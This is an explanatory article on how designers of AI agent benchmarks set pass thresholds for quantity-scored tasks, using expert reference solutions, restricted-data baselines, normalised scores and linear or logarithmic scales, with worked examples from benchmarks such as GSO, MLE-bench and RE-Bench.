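# Setting pass thresholds for AI agent benchmarks from expert reference solutions

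## What is a pass threshold, and when does a benchmark need one?

A pass threshold is the minimum score at which an AI agent's attempt at a task counts as a success, or the maximum score for measures where lower is better, such as prediction error or running time. Benchmark designers need a threshold when a task produces a number and they want to report success or failure. One way to set it is to run two solutions, one written by a skilled person with access to all the task's data and a simple one that doesn't use some of that data. The designers then choose a threshold between the two scores.

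An AI agent is a language model working inside a program, called the harness, that lets it run commands, edit files and use other tools over many steps. A benchmark is a collection of tasks for agents. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with set inputs and success criteria. A run, which Anthropic calls a "trial", is one agent's attempt at one task. A scorer, which may be code, another language model or a person, then judges what the run produced.

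Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark of command-line work, has 89 tasks. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task consists of a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off computing environment) where the agent works, tests that check the result, and an "oracle" solution that demonstrates one valid approach.

The pass rate is the share of runs that succeed. In *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 12 agents each attempted 48 computer-science research tasks once, and the best agent passed 58% of its runs. Other benchmarks repeat every task because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) describes how Terminal-Bench 2.0 is scored. An agent attempts each of the 89 tasks five times, its score on a task is the fraction of attempts that succeed,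 and its benchmark score is the average of its task scores.

All of this arithmetic requires each run to be marked as a success or a failure first. For some tasks that is easy, at least in principle.

### End states and quantities

Some tasks either succeed or fail, so nobody has to choose a pass threshold for them. When an agent is asked to book a flight, success depends, as Anthropic points out, on whether a reservation exists in the database, not on whether the agent says the flight is booked. Bug fixes are similar. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from reported problems in Python projects, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the ones that already worked.

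Scorers for these tasks do make mistakes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Some of the requests are deliberately impossible, and the scorer counted doing nothing as correct on those. But a better check would fix this error, because the tasks have a definite right end state that the scorer failed to distinguish from doing nothing.

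In query-optimize, a Terminal-Bench task, the agent must speed up a slow database query. The scorer runs the agent's query, measures how long it takes, and passes the run if the time falls below a set value. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) notes that the scorer then discards the measured time. Nothing about the database determines how fast the query must be for the agent to succeed, so a person had to choose the threshold.

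There is usually more than one defensible place to set a pass threshold. For tasks in which an agent must make existing software faster, *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) tracks whether the new program still passes its tests, whether it runs faster than the unmodified program, and whether it matches the speed of a reference solution. A designer could count any of these as a pass, but they require very different levels of skill.

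Some tasks are borderline cases. In *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run experiments and take readings from instruments, some tasks require a number that has one true value. No agent will hit it exactly, so the designers allow a tolerance, which is a threshold on the error. Other tasks are scored as a fraction, such as the share of hidden tests that a program passes. Designers can require 100% on these without much argument because it is the maximum score. Running time has no equivalent limit, since a faster solution may exist whatever the agent achieves.

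Quantity tasks make up about 20% of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Dong, Zhan and Hu classified the tests of all 89 tasks by whether each one checks a quantity against a threshold, a unique correct end state, or something else, and found 18 that compare a quantity with a threshold. They found none in samples of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified (where agents operate desktop software) and 20 from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. As they acknowledge, samples this small can't rule out true rates of up to 10 or 15%, so threshold tests are uncommon in those three benchmarks but not necessarily absent.

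That count doesn't represent agent benchmarks in general, because some consist almost entirely of tasks whose result is a quantity. Dong and colleagues name four. MLE-bench reuses machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, ALE-Bench draws on optimisation contests, and in SWE-fficiency and AlgoTune, agents speed up code. Much of the work in data science and engineering also has no finished state, only better and worse results.

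### Whether to have a threshold at all

A benchmark that reports a continuous score does not have to set a pass threshold. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) assembled tasks from 18 existing benchmarks and tabulated how each one decides on a pass. Eleven define a pass, and all eleven require complete success in the benchmark's own terms: the correct letter, an exact match, every test passed, or a score of 1. The other seven report only a continuous score. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko chose not to add pass marks to those seven, noting that any mark they picked at that stage would be picked after the grades were known.

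The table probably undercounts the thresholds in use. Terminal-Bench (in a later version than the one Dong and colleagues coded) is one of the eleven listed under the rule that the task's tests must pass, and tests under such a rule can include a threshold on runtime or error.

Designers who do set thresholds on quantities often have a practical reason. Raw scores from different tasks seldom share a scale. One of the 18 benchmarks, YC-Bench, scores an agent by the final funds of a company in dollars; ALE-Bench scores each problem in that problem's own units, and on at least one of them lower is better. An average over such numbers means nothing, whereas anyone can count passes. (Rescaling each score before averaging is the other way out. It produces a graded score, which keeps how far a run fell short of the threshold or went beyond it, and the choice between the two can change which agents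 look equally good.)

Some statistics also accept only successes and failures as input. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates an agent's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that the agent completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) fits a curve to successes and failures, so it first converts every continuous score into one or the other, using a separate threshold for each task that is chosen to represent human performance. For tasks from HCAST, METR's suite of software tasks, the threshold is the target score that the human testers were trying to reach. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, it is the average score of human runs that lasted between seven and nine hours. Most of the HCAST tasks that METR has made public need no conversion because they already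 return 0 or 1, according to *Think Fast* (2026).

### Why one threshold does not fit every task

The simplest rule is to use one threshold throughout a benchmark, and several benchmarks do. *Claw-Eval* (2026) uses 0.75 for all its tasks. *EverydayBench* (2026), which covers everyday digital work, requires 85% overall and at least 3 on every component of a task's grading rubric. *BixBench3* (2026) has agents reconstruct the analyses of published biology studies and sets the threshold for each resulting table or file at 0.80, the level that experts judged sufficient to preserve its main biological interpretation.

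A common threshold is reasonable when a given score means roughly the same thing on every task. *EverydayBench* and *BixBench3* make scores comparable beforehand, by writing a rubric for the task or by working out how closely a result should match the published one. How well the common threshold works depends on how consistently this is done across tasks.

Raw quantities come with no such translation, so the same threshold can be easy to pass in one task and out of reach in another. An accuracy threshold of 0.80 requires at least 80% of predictions to be correct. If 95% of a company's customers renew their contracts each year, a program that always predicts renewal (a trivial predictor) is right 95% of the time and passes without any skill. If the task is to predict whether a share price will rise tomorrow, probably nobody can reach 0.80, because the data do not contain the answer.

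*MLZero* (2025) lists results for Kaggle competitions used as MLE-bench tasks. In a contest to recognise cacti in aerial photographs, the median score is 0.9991. In Random Acts of Pizza, where entrants predicted which online requests for a free pizza would succeed, 0.6921 was enough for a bronze medal and 0.7648 for a silver one. If the threshold were 0.80 for both, at least half the entrants in the first contest would pass, but passing the second would take a score well above the silver-medal cutoff. An agent's pass rate on a set of such tasks would depend mostly on how many tasks like the cactus contest the designers included.

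For this reason, some benchmarks set a separate threshold for each task. Thresholds can differ widely within a benchmark. *StoreBench* (2026), in which agents run a simulated shop, derives each threshold from the measured results of reference strategies, and its thresholds range from 0.43 to 0.76.

### Where the number comes from

Per-task thresholds have four main sources.

- **A human ranking.** *MLE-bench* (2024) compares an agent's submission with the leaderboard of the original Kaggle competition and counts the attempt as a success if it would have earned at least a bronze medal.
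- **An expert solution.** Mang and colleagues take the code that a paper's authors released, delete the part that was the paper's contribution, ask the agent to write something better, and set the thresholds from the measured performance of the deleted code.
- **A published best result.** The designer looks up the best score in the research literature and uses it as the mark, an approach open to benchmarks such as AIRS-Bench and ResearchGym, which compare agents with published machine-learning results.
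- **A designer's judgement.** In Cowthello, a game-playing task from METR, the target is a win rate of 70% against each of three computer opponents.

Setting thresholds task by task does not make the tasks equally hard. *MLE-bench* varies the rank required for a medal with the number of teams, so that a given medal is meant to reflect a similar level of achievement in every competition. Yet *MLE-World* (2026) reports that, of the 17 of these tasks it used, 12 never yielded a gold medal and one with a small leaderboard produced more than half of all golds. In the cactus contest, a gold medal requires a perfect score because many teams had one. Ranks avoid the problem of comparing scores in different units, but they depend on who entered the competition and how many teams scored near the top.

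A threshold based on an expert solution does not require a field of competitors, which most tasks never had. It can also be quite exact. For example, the FrontierCS 2 task SVG-EAR concerns a method for generating video faster. To pass, the agent's code must take at most 0.96 times as long as the original authors' code, and three measures of picture quality must stay within small margins of the original's values (0.25 decibels for one of them). The agent must meet all of these requirements on every test workload, including some it never sees while working.

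Matching or beating an expert is a strict standard, though, and many designers want to credit work that falls somewhat short of it. To do that, they need a second, lower reference score as well as the expert's. Suppose the expert reaches an accuracy of 0.90 and an agent reaches 0.87. If a crude solution to the same task scores 0.88, the agent has done worse than the crude solution, but if the crude solution scores 0.60, the agent has closed most of the gap between it and the expert. The agent is 0.03 below the expert in both cases, so that difference alone doesn't show how well it did.

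The method therefore uses two anchors, which are solutions whose measured scores fix points on the scoring scale. The upper anchor, with score *e*, is the expert solution, written by a skilled person with access to all the task's data. The lower anchor, with score *b*, is the restricted-data baseline, a simple solution run without some of that data. The gap is the difference between the two scores.

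The search problem in *GRAFT* (2026), a system for finding useful tables in large data collections, is an example of what restricting the data can mean, although *GRAFT* is not a benchmark for agents. A user starts with one base table that contains the column to predict. Some of the 11,345 other tables in the collection would improve the prediction if the user could find them and combine them with the base table. If this were an agent task, *b* would be the score of a simple model trained on the base table alone, and *e* would be the score of an expert who had found the helpful tables and used them well.

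Other benchmarks use pairs of anchors with a different restriction, or with no restriction on the data. *AutoLab* (2026), a benchmark of long research and engineering tasks, lists a baseline anchor, a reference anchor, the metric, and whether higher or lower is better for every task. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses a language model answering by itself as the lower anchor and a specialist model built for the job as the upper one. Its main measure is how much of the distance between them an agent covers. Adding a pass threshold to such a scale means deciding how much of that distance is enough.

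## How is a threshold computed from an expert solution and a baseline?

The designer places the threshold some fraction of the way from the baseline's score to the expert's. If α stands for that fraction, the pass threshold τ is:

τ = *b* + α(*e* − *b*)

At α = 0 a run only has to match the baseline, at α = 1 it has to match the expert, and at α = 0.5 it has to get halfway from the baseline to the expert. Measuring *b* and *e* takes much longer than applying the formula, because the two scores have to be comparable with each other and with later agents' scores.

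### The procedure

No published benchmark seems to document the whole method with a restricted-data baseline, so the steps below combine practices from several benchmarks that each document part of it.

1. Fix the data and the metric, and list the data that the baseline may not use.
2. Run the expert solution with all the data and score it on the test set.
3. Run the baseline on the restricted data and score it on the same test set.
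4. Repeat both runs with several random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices, such as the order in which it sees the training examples). The average scores are *e* and *b*.
5. Subtract *b* from *e* to get the gap.
6. Choose α, preferably before running any agents. The choice needs its own justification.
7. Compute τ.
8. Test τ on solutions whose quality is already known. Good ones should pass and bad ones should fail.

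For the first step, a designer could follow *DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing data-science agents. *DSGym* defines a prediction task by a training set, a test set and a metric. It gives agents read-only access to the data files and scores each submission in a separate process, so an agent can't alter the data or interfere with the scoring. The designer could run the expert solution and the baseline in the same environment, changing only which files each one can open.

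A designer can restrict the baseline's data by withholding, for example, whole files, some of the columns or some of the rows. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026), in which agents develop ways of training language models, trains its baseline for data-selection tasks on 384 examples picked at random from a pool of 3,840. It picks these examples before any agent begins and reuses them throughout. A new random sample would give a slightly different *b*, so drawing one for each agent would give the agents different thresholds.

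The most severe restriction is to withhold the data altogether. Nie and colleagues did this with five language models on questions from existing data-science benchmarks, and discarded every question that at least three models still answered correctly. Their purpose was to filter tasks, but the results also matter for setting thresholds. On QRData, a set of questions about statistics and causes, withholding the files lowered performance by only 40.5% on average. If a solution does nearly as well without the data as with it, the two anchors are close together, and the gap between them is a poor measure of how well an agent uses data.

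Repeating the runs matters because errors in *b* and *e* carry over into τ. The formula can also be written as τ = (1 − α)*b* + α*e*, which is a weighted average of the two anchors. Suppose that their errors are independent, with standard errors SE_b and SE_e (a standard error is the typical size of the error in an average). The standard error of τ is then:

√((1 − α)² SE_b² + α² SE_e²)

With α = 0.5 and a standard error of 0.01 on each anchor, the threshold has a standard error of about 0.007. An agent that scores 0.003 below a threshold of 0.80 fails, but better measurements of the anchors could easily have lowered the threshold enough for it to pass.

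Running times vary between repeats even when a program makes no random choices, because other activity on the machine can slow it down. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* describes how two benchmarks of code speedups handle this. SWE-Perf runs each test 20 times and filters out outlying running times. SWE-fficiency accepts a task only if the expert's version cuts the running time by more than twice the standard deviation of its own running times.

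An agent can meet a threshold of 10 seconds more easily on a faster machine. Dong and colleagues therefore keep the baseline and expert programs fixed but time both again on the machine that runs the agents, and they use only the ratios between the times to compute the score.

OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* describes checks that would work well for the last step. The benchmark's problems have numerical answers, and for each one its designers check that analysts who make different but reasonable choices still get an accepted result, and that plausible but incorrect analyses fail. For a threshold between two anchors, the solutions that should pass could include a fresh run of the expert solution and a competent solution that takes another approach. The baseline and a trivial predictor should both fail.

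Setting α = 1 puts the threshold at the expert solution's average score, *e*, so the expert solution will often fail. If its scores vary symmetrically around *e*, about half of its reruns will fall below the threshold. To make the expert solution pass reliably, a designer needs an α somewhat below 1 or a margin that allows for the variation.

Designers also have to decide whether to disclose τ. METR told the people who attempted its HCAST tasks what the target score was. In FrontierCS 2, Mang and colleagues tell agents after each attempt at improving the code how many of the practice workloads meet the threshold on each metric, but never show them the expert solution's score. An agent that knows the threshold may stop as soon as it reaches it, so its final score can understate what it could have done.

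### The normalised score

The normalised score *s* turns an agent's score *x* into a position in the gap:

*s* = (*x* − *b*) / (*e* − *b*)

The baseline has *s* = 0 and the expert has *s* = 1. An agent that beats the expert scores above 1, and one that does worse than the baseline scores below 0.

The same formulas work whether higher or lower scores are better, because in both cases a run passes exactly when *s* is at least α. If higher scores are better, a run passes when *x* ≥ *b* + α(*e* − *b*). Subtracting *b* from both sides gives *x* − *b* ≥ α(*e* − *b*), and dividing by the gap *e* − *b*, which is positive, gives *s* ≥ α. If lower scores are better, a run passes when *x* ≤ *b* + α(*e* − *b*). The gap is then negative, so subtracting *b* and dividing by the gap reverses the inequality and again gives *s* ≥ α.

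Suppose a task scores predictions by accuracy, and the baseline reaches 0.70 and the expert 0.90. With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.70 + 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.80. An agent that reaches 0.78 has closed 40% of the gap between the baseline and the expert (*s* = 0.08/0.20 = 0.40), so it fails. It would just have passed with α = 0.4.

Suppose the task is to predict delivery times and the metric is average error in minutes. The baseline's error is 12 and the expert's is 8, so the gap is −4 and the threshold is 12 + 0.5 × (−4) = 10. An agent with an average error of 9 has *s* = (9 − 12)/(8 − 12) = 0.75 and passes.

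The formula for *s* predates agent benchmarks. Dong and colleagues credit it to research on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), where Mnih and colleagues used it in 2015 for programs that learned to play Atari video games. Random play scored 0 and a human player scored 1, or 100%, so results could be compared across games with different scoring systems. The same fraction appears in research on whether weak models can supervise stronger ones, under the name "performance gap recovered". There, the lower anchor is the weak model's score and the upper anchor is the score of a strong model trained on correct answers. The fraction measures how much of the gap between them the strong model closes when it is trained on the weak model's answers instead.

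These uses of *s* produce graded scores. Comparing *s* with α turns the score into a pass or a failure. When designers keep the graded score, they often limit its range. Dong and colleagues replace negative values with 0 and values above 3 with 3, so that no single task can dominate an average. Such limits don't affect which runs pass, as long as α lies between them.

The value of *s* depends heavily on which results are used as anchors. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) scores agents on Kaggle competitions with the worst human result at 0 and the best at 100. For MLE-bench's Kaggle competitions, Dong and colleagues put the median submission at 0 and a gold medal at 1. In a hypothetical competition, the worst entrant scored 0.50, the median was 0.90, a gold medal required 0.95 and the winner scored 0.96. An agent that scored 0.92 would get 91 out of 100 on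 the first scale and 0.40 out of 1 on the second. With α = 0.5, it would pass on the first scale and fail on the second.

### Linear and logarithmic scales

When the anchors are far apart, the formula for τ can set a threshold that requires only a small part of the expert's speedup. In another constructed example, the baseline program takes 100 seconds and the expert's takes 1 second. With α = 0.5, the threshold is 100 + 0.5 × (1 − 100) = 50.5 seconds. An agent passes by making the program about twice as fast, although the expert made it 100 times as fast. To close the other half of the gap, the agent would have to speed up the program by another factor of about 50.

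A designer can avoid this by taking logarithms of the scores before applying the formula:

log τ = log *b* + α(log *e* − log *b*), or equivalently τ = *b*(*e*/*b*)^α

With α = 0.5 this gives the geometric mean of the anchors, √(100 × 1) = 10 seconds, so an agent needs a tenfold speedup to pass. An agent that gets the time down to 20 seconds passes on the linear scale (*s* = 0.81) but fails on the logarithmic scale (*s* = 0.35).

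The linear threshold also depends on whether the designer measures performance in seconds or as a speedup over the baseline. In speedups, the baseline scores 1 and the expert scores 100, so the halfway point is a speedup of 50.5, which corresponds to a running time of just under 2 seconds. In seconds, the same two programs and the same α give a threshold of 50.5 seconds. The logarithmic threshold is 10 seconds either way.

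Dong and colleagues derive the logarithmic scale from two requirements for scoring a positive quantity such as running time. The unit shouldn't matter, so the credit should depend only on the ratio *r* between the new value and the baseline. Credit should also add up when improvements multiply. A twofold speedup followed by a fivefold one is a tenfold speedup, so the credits for the two stages should sum to the credit for the whole. If *f*(*r*) is the credit for a ratio *r*, the additivity requirement is *f*(*rq*) = *f*(*r*) + *f*(*q*). The only continuous functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm. Choosing the multiple that gives the expert a score of 1 produces the logarithmic version of *s*:

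*s* = log(*x*/*b*) / log(*e*/*b*)

This argument depends mostly on the additivity requirement, because the linear score doesn't depend on the unit either. Switching from seconds to minutes divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number. The choice between the two scales depends on whether equal ratios should earn equal credit, and that depends on what the benchmark is for. If a company runs the program every night and pays for it by the second, an agent that cuts the time from 100 seconds to 50.5 has delivered half of the expert's savings, and the linear scale correctly gives it half the credit. If the benchmark is meant to measure skill at optimising code, the logarithmic scale seems better, because the first doubling in speed is often the easiest and the linear scale gives it half of all the credit.

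The logarithmic scale doesn't suit every metric. Dong and colleagues recommend the linear scale for quantities with no natural zero, and they put Kaggle metrics in that group. A correlation, for example, can be zero or negative, in which case it has no logarithm. For accuracy, the threshold depends on whether the designer takes the logarithm of the accuracy or of the error rate. With anchors of 0.70 and 0.90, the threshold is an accuracy of 0.79 using accuracies and 0.83 using error rates.

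The choice of scale makes less difference when the anchors are close. In the delivery example, with errors of 12 and 8 minutes, the threshold is 9.8 minutes on a logarithmic scale and 10 on a linear one. The choice matters most for quantities that vary by large factors, where it affects averages as well as thresholds. On ALE-Bench, where one problem's contest score spans four orders of magnitude, Dong and colleagues found that 5% of the tasks accounted for 79% of the total linear score. With logarithms, the top 5% accounted for 11%.

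RE-Bench's designers chose a scale for each task, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* lists the scoring functions. The two tasks about reducing running time use the logarithm of the time. Two others ask the agent to lower a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. They subtract 1.5 from the loss and take the logarithm of the result. On that scale, cutting the loss from 3.5 to 2.5 counts as much as cutting it from 2.5 to 2.0, because each step halves the distance to 1.5. Tasks scored by a win rate or by the percentage of problems solved use no logarithm. RE-Bench then normalises these values with the formula for *s*, so that the agent's starting solution scores 0 and the designers' reference solution scores 1.

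### How existing benchmarks set their thresholds

Most well-known benchmarks that turn a quantity into a pass or a failure don't set the threshold at a fraction of the gap between the baseline and the expert solution. Some use only the expert solution, one uses only the baseline, and MLE-bench uses a ranking.

Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GSO*, ask for a share of the expert's speedup. GSO consists of 102 tasks in which an agent must make existing software faster, and the expert solution is the change that the software's own developers made. A run passes if the agent's code is correct and reaches at least 95% of the developers' speedup. (*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* describes the rule as matching or exceeding the developers, which is slightly stricter than GSO's definition.)

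A threshold of 95% of the developers' speedup requires an agent to close a smaller share of the gap between the baseline and the developers' version when that speedup is small. If the developers made a program 10 times as fast, the agent needs a speedup of 9.5. The unmodified program has a speedup of 1, so the agent must close 8.5/9, or 94%, of the gap. If the developers' speedup was 1.2, the agent needs 1.14 and must close 70% of the gap. At a developer speedup of 1.05, the threshold drops to 0.9975, and an agent could pass without changing anything. GSO avoids that case by selecting tests on which the developers' version is at least 1.2 times as fast, or 1.1 times for tasks with few tests.

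Many GSO tasks have several performance tests, so the scorer has to combine their speedups into one number before applying the threshold. Shetty and colleagues give the example of an agent whose code has a speedup of 1,000 on one test and 0.1 on another, meaning it runs ten times slower on the second. The geometric mean of these speedups is 10, which looks like a great success. GSO instead uses the harmonic mean, which is about 0.2 here, so that an enormous gain on one test can't make up for a serious slowdown on another.

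METR's threshold for RE-Bench is an average of human scores, which corresponds to α = 1 with that average as *e*. On tasks scored by the logarithm of running time, averaging the scores is the same as taking the geometric mean of the times. If two people got a program down to 10 and 40 seconds, the threshold would be 20 seconds, where an ordinary average would give 25. METR told people to get the best score they could, and they had access to AI tools, so *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* warns that their scores may be biased upwards, which would raise the threshold.

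In MLE-bench, a bronze medal requires a place in the top 40% in competitions with fewer than 250 teams, the top 100 in those with 250 to 999 teams, and the top 10% in those with 1,000 or more. In a competition with 200 teams, the threshold is the score of the team in 80th place. Because the medal depends on rank rather than distance from the best score, the threshold may be very close to that score or far below it.

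MLE-bench can't always score agents and people on the same data, because Kaggle often keeps its test sets private even after a competition ends. In those cases the designers built new test sets from the public training data, usually by setting aside 10% of it, so an agent's score comes from one test set and the medal threshold from another. *MLE-bench* reports that the designers checked whether an example submission scored similarly on both, and that they expected scores to be comparable, especially on average. Small differences can still matter in competitions where many teams have almost the same score.

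*MLToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning development tasks, sets its thresholds from the baseline alone. An agent must improve on the baseline by an amount that depends on the baseline's score and can't fall below a set minimum. A rule like this can put the threshold beyond the metric's limit. For example, requiring a 10% gain over a baseline accuracy of 0.95 would give a threshold of 1.045. *MLToolBench* checked the limits of each synthetic task's metric and found no threshold out of reach. A threshold based on the gap between the baseline and the expert doesn't need this check as long as α is at most 1, because the expert's run has already matched or beaten it with the task's data.

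When a task has several metrics, the designer must either combine them or give each its own threshold. FrontierCS 2 requires a run to meet every threshold on every workload, which is much stricter than setting a threshold on an overall score. It also gives each run an overall score, and most of the runs that beat the expert solution on that score still missed a threshold on at least one metric or workload. A few runs passed even though their overall score was no higher than the expert's.

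The same choice arises with normalised scores. Suppose an agent closes 90% of the gap in speed and 30% of the gap in memory use. At α = 0.5, it passes if the designer averages the two scores, which gives 60%, but fails if each score has to reach α. Requiring every metric to pass is equivalent to applying α to the lowest *s*.

*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) applies the lowest-score rule to tasks with several criteria and then adds a threshold on consistency. For each experiment, the scorer computes a ratio for every criterion and keeps the lowest, and the agent passes if that ratio is at least 1. A trial gets the top grade if the agent passes at least 95% of the experiments, and a middle grade if it passes fewer but its average ratio is at least 1. An agent that does very well on most experiments but badly on a tenth of them can therefore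 have a high average and still miss the top grade.

The table applies five of these rules to the constructed program that takes 100 seconds in the baseline version and 1 second in the expert's. It leaves out MLE-bench's rule, which requires a leaderboard.

| Rule | Where it comes from | Slowest time that passes | Speedup over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the gap in seconds | τ formula, linear scale | 50.5 s | 2× |
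| Half the gap in log seconds | τ formula, logarithmic scale | 10 s | 10× |
| 95% of the expert's speedup | GSO | 1.05 s | 95× |
| The average human result (here, 1 s) | METR's threshold for RE-Bench | 1 s | 100× |
| 0.96 times the expert's running time | SVG-EAR task in FrontierCS 2 | 0.96 s | 104× |

An agent that cuts the program's runtime to 5 seconds, a 20-fold speedup, passes under both versions of the half-gap rule and fails under the other three.

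## Does the gap measure the skill under test?

A designer who withholds data from the baseline usually wants to know whether an agent can find and use that data. Suppose the task is to forecast daily bicycle rentals in a city, and one of several hundred files in the agent's environment holds weather records. The baseline never opens that file. If the expert outscores the baseline only because of the weather records, an agent that scores well must have found and used them, and nobody has to read its run to check.

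Many agent tasks involve this kind of search. *DataClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial data analysis, has a set of relevant sources for each question but doesn't identify them for the agent or provide complete documentation of how the tables are organised.

A high score shows that the search succeeded only if nothing else could have produced it. Usually something else could, because the expert solution differs from the baseline in method as well as in data. The expert cleans the data more carefully, builds better input variables and tunes a stronger model, and all of that would raise the score on the baseline's data too. (Some experts also rely on knowledge that is in none of the files.)

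### Separating data from method

Two methods and two sets of data make four combinations, and the formula for τ uses only two of them. In this constructed example, the scores are accuracies:

| | Restricted data | Full data |
|---|---|---|
| Simple method | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Expert method | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The baseline is the top-left cell and the expert solution is the bottom-right, so the gap is 0.20 and the halfway threshold is 0.70. If the task is meant to test finding data, this threshold gives the wrong result for two kinds of agent. An agent that models as well as the expert but never finds the withheld file scores 0.75 and passes, while one that finds the file but uses the simple method scores 0.64 and fails.

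Let *m* be the score of the expert method on the restricted data, here 0.75. The gap then splits into two parts:

*e* − *b* = (*m* − *b*) + (*e* − *m*) = 0.15 + 0.05

If the method changes first, three quarters of the gap (0.15) comes from the method and one quarter (0.05) from the data. If the data changes first, the data adds 0.04 and the method adds 0.16. The split depends on the order because the withheld file helps the expert method slightly more than the simple one, which statisticians call an interaction.

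Interactions can be much larger than that. In *From Intent to Improvement*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches an online repository for datasets to train language models on. They trained three models on the same search results and tested them on mathematics. The weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, gained 25.12 points, nearly seven times the 3.67 gained by the strongest, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Qwen2.5-7B gained 14.66. A designer who tests the withheld data only with the simple method could therefore badly misjudge how much it would help a capable agent.

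### A threshold that requires the data

A pass shows that the agent used the withheld data only if the threshold is higher than the score a skilled solution can reach without that data. In the example, τ must be above 0.75. Equivalently, the threshold fraction α must be greater than (*m* − *b*)/(*e* − *b*), which is also 0.75 here. The designer can find *m* by also running the expert method on the restricted data, which takes one more set of runs.

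The threshold τ also needs a margin above *m*, since an agent with the expert's method and none of the withheld data would pass about half its runs if τ were equal to *m*, which is 0.75. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01. A threshold of 0.77 is two standard deviations above *m*, so this agent would pass about 2% of its runs, while the expert solution with all the data would almost always pass.

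With a standard deviation of 0.02, the same rule gives a threshold of 0.79, and the expert solution fails about 31% of the time. With 0.03, the threshold is 0.81, which is above the expert's average score. To keep both kinds of error near 2%, the difference *e* − *m* must be at least four standard deviations. If the difference is smaller, the score of a single run can't reliably show whether the agent used the data. The designer could apply the threshold to an average of several runs, which varies less, or choose a task in which the data matters more.

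To estimate *m* fairly, the designer should also let the expert rework the solution to get the best possible score on the restricted data. If the designer only deletes the weather file and reruns the expert's original program, the program may do badly for reasons unrelated to the weather, such as settings chosen for the full set of variables. That would make *m*, and therefore the threshold, too low.

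Even then, *m* limits only agents whose methods are no better than the expert's. An agent that builds a better model could pass without the withheld data. The most direct check is to delete the file from the environment and run the agents themselves. If an agent still passes, its passes in the ordinary environment aren't evidence that it found the file.

A designer learns less from a failing score than from a passing one. An agent that scores 0.72 may have missed the file, or found it and then built a mediocre model. A designer who wants to test the search alone can keep the method fixed and let the agent choose only the data. Chen and colleagues did this when they compared their system with four other ways of finding datasets. They used the same models, training procedure and tests for each, and took at most 2,000 examples from any one dataset. The differences between the five results therefore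 reflect the data each system found.

The comparison with models that had no extra training is harder to interpret. Training on almost any relevant data may help a little, for instance by teaching a model the expected answer format. A model trained on randomly chosen datasets would be a better lower anchor for measuring the value of a good search.

Another option is to record which sources the agent uses instead of inferring them from the score. *DSABench* (2026), which has 815 tasks drawn from a registry of 303 database names, checks whether the agent selected exactly the right sources and carried out every required step on them. It doesn't separately score the final written answer. Recording sources works only if the designers can list in advance the sources a good solution needs.

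### How benchmarks test whether information matters

Some benchmarks check the value of information directly, although they don't set thresholds between two anchors. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses, in which the agent's records are incomplete. A simulated operator knows the missing facts and reveals them if the agent asks about the right vehicle, nurse or road. An optimisation program, or solver, then scores the agent's plan against the true conditions. The best possible plan has a loss of 0, and a plan that can't be carried out has a loss of 1. Any other plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best one, capped at 1.

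The solver also calculates what each hidden fact is worth, a quantity called its regret:

regret = the minimum, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

The regret is the loss the safest plan can still incur when the planner doesn't know whether the fact holds. If one plan is best either way, the regret is 0 and the planner didn't need to ask.

A fact can change the best achievable score and still have no value for the decision. In a candy-blending task, the highest possible profit is $2,800. It would be $3,250 if the glucose syrup price had not changed from the one in the records, and $5,110 if the maltose price had not. But the best blend is the same at either glucose syrup price, so a planner who never learns the new one loses nothing and has a regret of 0. The maltose price does change the best blend, and a planner who never learns it has a regret of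 0.093. To measure the value of information, a designer has to score solutions made with and without it under the same true conditions.

Before accepting a task, Tang and colleagues check whether plans that are optimal without the hidden facts are still optimal when the facts are applied. This is the same idea as measuring *m*, because they give a very good method, the solver, only the restricted information and check that it falls short. In some cases the solver can prove that every such plan fails, but in others they test only one stored plan, which is weaker evidence because another plan might succeed.

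They then ran four language models on every task twice, once with all the facts supplied and once with the facts available only from the operator. The average loss of the first plan was between 0.03 and 0.26 with all the facts, and between 0.60 and 0.98 when the models had to ask for them. Each model is compared with itself, so a difference in planning ability can't explain the increase. For all four models, the increase was larger than the loss with full information, so missing facts did more damage than poor planning. The runs used a single random seed, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise.

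Many of the facts that matter have a "twin", a similar fact about another object that doesn't change the best plan. In one task, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline changes the plan, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline doesn't. Before making their first plan, the three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins. They were only slightly better at finding useful facts than similar-sounding useless ones. A benchmark for finding data could likewise include decoy files, because an agent that opens every file will eventually open the right one.

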